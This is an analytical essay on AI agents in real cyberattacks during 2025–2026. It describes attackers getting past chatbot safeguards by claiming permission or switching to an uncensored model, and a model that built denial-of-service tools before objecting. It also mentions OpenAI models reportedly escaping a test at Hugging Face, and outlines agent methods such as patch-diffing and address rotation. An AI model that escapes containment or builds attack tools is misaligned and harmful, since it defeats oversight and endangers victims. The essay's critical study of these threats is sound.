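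In ESET's defense, it published the important caveat immediately, before it knew where the samples came from. If a criminal had written PromptLock, waiting to identify the author would have delayed a useful warning. The NYU experiments also showed that the basic design works, and criminals did move toward AI-driven ransomware. In July 2026, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on a campaign called JadePuffer, and in November, *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) described ransomware attacks carried out partly by people and partly by an agent.

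These later attacks do not make PromptLock evidence of what criminals were doing in August 2025. They also do not support the boldest claim in ESET's press release, where its researcher Anton Cherepanov said that AI had removed "the need for teams of skilled developers". A university engineering team made the sample that prompted his remark, and the team's paper has six authors.

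## What have AI agents done in real intrusions?

In 2026, AI agents scanned networks, collected passwords and launched exploits against real organisations. People still chose the goals and set up the tools. In the clearest case of theft, a person broke in before the agents started running. In November, Google described a system that it says attacked websites with nobody directing it.

### Security-testing tools in the wrong hands

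Many of these attackers used agentic penetration-testing frameworks, which let AI agents run security-testing tools. Companies use these frameworks to look for vulnerabilities in their own networks, but anyone can download the open-source ones. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counted 154 open-source frameworks for offensive use.

In May, Google described how a group with suspected links to China had used two AI agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a technology company in Japan and a well-known East Asian security platform. Hexstrike kept a running record of what it had learned about the target's exposed systems, and the agent used that record to choose which scanning tool to run next. Strix, which divides the work among several agents, looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real. Google saw this as a sign that attackers are moving toward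 attacks that need little human oversight, but it described only scanning and checking, which come before a break-in.

### A password theft in under six hours

Google published a more serious case on 8 September. Between April and June, a criminal apparently seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that ran its systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant investigators traced the campaign and found that the attacker started using agents only after breaking in. The attacker built the agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and used the victim's cloud as a base for attacking other organisations.

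The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in. When something went wrong, they found and fixed the fault. They kept changing the internet address that their traffic came from, using addresses that belonged to a legitimate organisation, which made the traffic look harmless. They needed no one's approval for these steps. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of third parties' credentials.

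The attack was semi-autonomous because a person made the first break-in and gave the instructions, while agents ran the scanning and theft. Some coverage attributed more of the attack to the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by saying attackers "used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource", but later says the attacker compromised the cloud before deploying the agents.

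The evidence is good by the standards of this subject because Mandiant worked from a real victim's systems. But the number of stolen credentials is a poor guide to the damage, since some have expired and others give access to nothing valuable. Attackers have also begun to automate the sorting of useful credentials from useless ones. CyberInsider reports that GTIG found an exposed server running an agent-based system called Recon, which could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including logins for cloud and AI services.

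GTIG said the campaign mattered for its speed and independence and used no new hacking technique. News outlets reported GTIG's caveat differently. CyberInsider reported that GTIG had not seen attackers use a system that finds and exploits zero-days end to end by itself against real targets. SiliconANGLE reported a broader claim, that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines of any kind in real use.

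### What attackers asked their chatbots to do

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), published by Cisco Talos on 4 August, examines how people used AI agents. It draws on what Talos calls "a significant corpus" of prompt logs from attackers' computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Talos sorts the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and looking for software flaws, either for research or to claim the rewards that companies pay for reports of them.

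Some people in the last group may not be attackers, since looking for flaws is often legal and useful. The sample also contains only people who used AI and left the logs where Talos could find them, so it can show what such people do but can't by itself support the opening claim that attackers' use of AI "is exploding". Talos chose its examples to cover the range of what it found, so they don't show which uses are most common.

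Talos found that beginners could get a model to produce malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs did little and the beginners could not improve them. Skilled attackers got sophisticated results from the same kind of tools. The models' safeguards stopped few people in either group, and users could usually get past them by claiming to have permission for the work. One attacker who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which complied. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, but only after it had built the tools.

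Three months before Google announced the era of autonomous attacks, Talos declared that the era of agentic attackers had "effectively arrived". Its evidence was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and no criminal was involved. Talos wrote that only malicious intent was missing, and that attackers would supply it in time. Talos had evidently not yet seen criminals' agents do anything comparable.

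### Cases from August to October

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes late-August attacks on PaperCut's software for managing office printers. Attackers were already exploiting two previously unknown flaws when the flaws became public. Security researchers then used language models to write working exploits within a day. The security firm GreyNoise tracked a campaign that began hitting hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure. In one of them, the attacker gained administrator rights over the whole Windows network within minutes.

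The attackers in that campaign are believed to have written their exploits with language models, which would make the campaign AI-assisted. Their speed inside the network does not prove that they used an AI agent.

Agents had a larger part in a campaign that IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported on 19 October, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that over 1,200 sites were attacked, so roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded. It also reports that some of the successful intrusions cost about 50 dollars each. That figure leaves out the computing time used by the eleven or so failed attempts for each success, so it is not the average cost of a breach.

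*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that some criminals have hijacked companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems, leaving the companies to pay for the computing. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

According to Riley, Google saw an attacker use CAIRN, a framework that uses several agents, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another attacker customised a framework called PentAGI and used it to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia from late August to early October, though scanning an organisation falls well short of breaking into it. In both cases the framework automated separate steps of an attack.

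The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns analysed by the security company TrendAI, which included both autonomous and AI-assisted attacks. The number of agents doesn't measure the software's autonomy, because it depends on how the designers divided up the work. A system with one agent could need less human help than a system with 44.

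On 30 October, Google and Mandiant published advice on defending against another framework, ARTEX, and others like it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that attackers had used such frameworks in "highly-automated intrusions", a phrase that does not rule out human involvement. A later article, Marchive's *Artex : le DIVD donne un aperçu précieux de ce à quoi s’attendre* (2026), reports that DIVD, a Dutch non-profit that warns people about security flaws in their systems, appears to have experienced an attack of this kind and has shared what it learned. Its account is useful because DIVD, unlike most of those who describe these attacks, does not sell protection against them.

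### exploit_agent

Google announced its most striking case on 16 November, in a report subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The system, which GTIG calls exploit_agent, relies on the fact that a security update can reveal the flaw it repairs. For example, if a new version of a program adds a check on who may open a certain page, anyone who compares the new code with the old can guess that the old version let in people it should have kept out. Many owners take days or weeks to install an update, and attackers can use the flaw against them until they do. Security specialists call a flaw that is already public an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day.

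Attackers have long made such comparisons by hand. exploit_agent made them continuously for popular web applications, using several models, some of which ran on machines the attacker controlled. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and launched it automatically.

GTIG found the system on a staging server that was open to the internet. Attackers use staging servers to store tools and stolen files, and this one also held victims' data and scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks. Other scripts installed webshells, small programs that let an intruder keep controlling a web server, and one deleted rival attackers' webshells. The operator seemed to favour French websites in media, entertainment and education. Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

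People built exploit_agent and connected it to the models. Its configuration file includes a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the models' access keys "right here, not in the chat". Given that wording, a chatbot may have written the file for its user, though a person could have written it too. Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking based on comments like this one, and Otto notes that the researchers did not name a group or a country.

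### Was it the first?

A system can be autonomous even though people built and configured it, as long as nobody directs it afterwards. According to Google, nobody directed this system between the release of an update and the launch of the exploit.

It is less clear what happened next. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google claims only that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Otto describes this more broadly, as an attack that AI ran without a human at any stage. After a successful exploit, a person or software still has to search the victim's systems and take the data. The server had scripts for that work, and a person could have run them.

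"Discovery" also overstates what exploit_agent did. The software's makers had already found and fixed the flaws, and the agent worked backwards from the fixes, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. GTIG itself suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to point models at patched flaws, because the amount of code to examine is limited.

Riley writes that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines before and that this had now changed. But if GTIG's September caveat covered only zero-days, as CyberInsider reported, exploit_agent does not change it, because the system attacks flaws that already have patches.

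The claim also comes only from Google. Riley, Otto and Matthews all relied on Google's findings, so their articles do not confirm it independently. The stolen data is good evidence that the server's owner attacked real organisations, but weaker evidence about the agent's role, since the owner could have obtained some or all of the data with the other scripts.

Eight days later, Unit 42 published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). It describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions on several platforms. The agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. The study supports Google's broader point that attackers now deploy agents, but it does not confirm what exploit_agent did. Unit 42 has a commercial interest here too, and lists 15 of its parent company's products and services above the article.

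### A new era of familiar attacks

The November findings are less dramatic than Google's declaration on releasing them that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Agents that run without restraint leave so many traces that, for now, their attacks are easier to detect. Many of the exploits that models write also fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most of them did not work and AI had probably written them. Google did not attribute them to exploit_agent.

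John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, agrees that the methods are mostly old. He told Matthews that attackers are still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". His reply is reasonable, because speed and scale make old methods more dangerous. An attacker who can try 1,200 websites with little effort can fail at 1,100 of them and still break into 100. If exploits arrive in a day, a company that takes two weeks to install updates is exposed for most of that time. Setting off alerts also matters less when the attacker finishes before anyone reads them.

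But the evidence for the reply is uneven. The six-hour theft supports the point about speed, and the October website campaign supports the point about scale. For exploit_agent, Google has shown that the system could work fast but not how many sites it broke into. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. However, that is a single month, and the count includes flaws that people found without AI.

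### How many attacks have agents run alone?

Miessler also built *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023. It classifies 197 as AI assisting a human, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own. The last two groups made up none of the 27 attacks listed for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025 and 79 of the 177 for 2026 so far.

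According to the site, its counts cover what people noticed and wrote up, not everything that happened. A rise in reports could partly reflect growing interest in the subject. Of the 289 attacks, only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, 201 were reported by one, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

The site also grades the evidence, and it rates 146 attacks as "confirmed", meaning that a model provider, a victim, a government or the main investigator has stated, with evidence, that AI was used. The rating does not cover how much of the attack the AI ran, so an attack can be "confirmed" and graded as run by AI alone even if there is little evidence that no person was directing it.

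The 25 attacks graded as run by AI alone are hard to reconcile with Google's claim of a "first". Google published that claim only a day before the site's count, so nearly all the others must have become public earlier. The JadePuffer campaign, for example, had been presented in July as the first fully agentic ransomware. Some of the 25 may have had more human help than their grade implies, or may have automated a different part of the attack. Google's sentence can also be read as saying that this was the first such attack Google had identified. That narrower claim is compatible with earlier cases, and it is the one Google's evidence supports.
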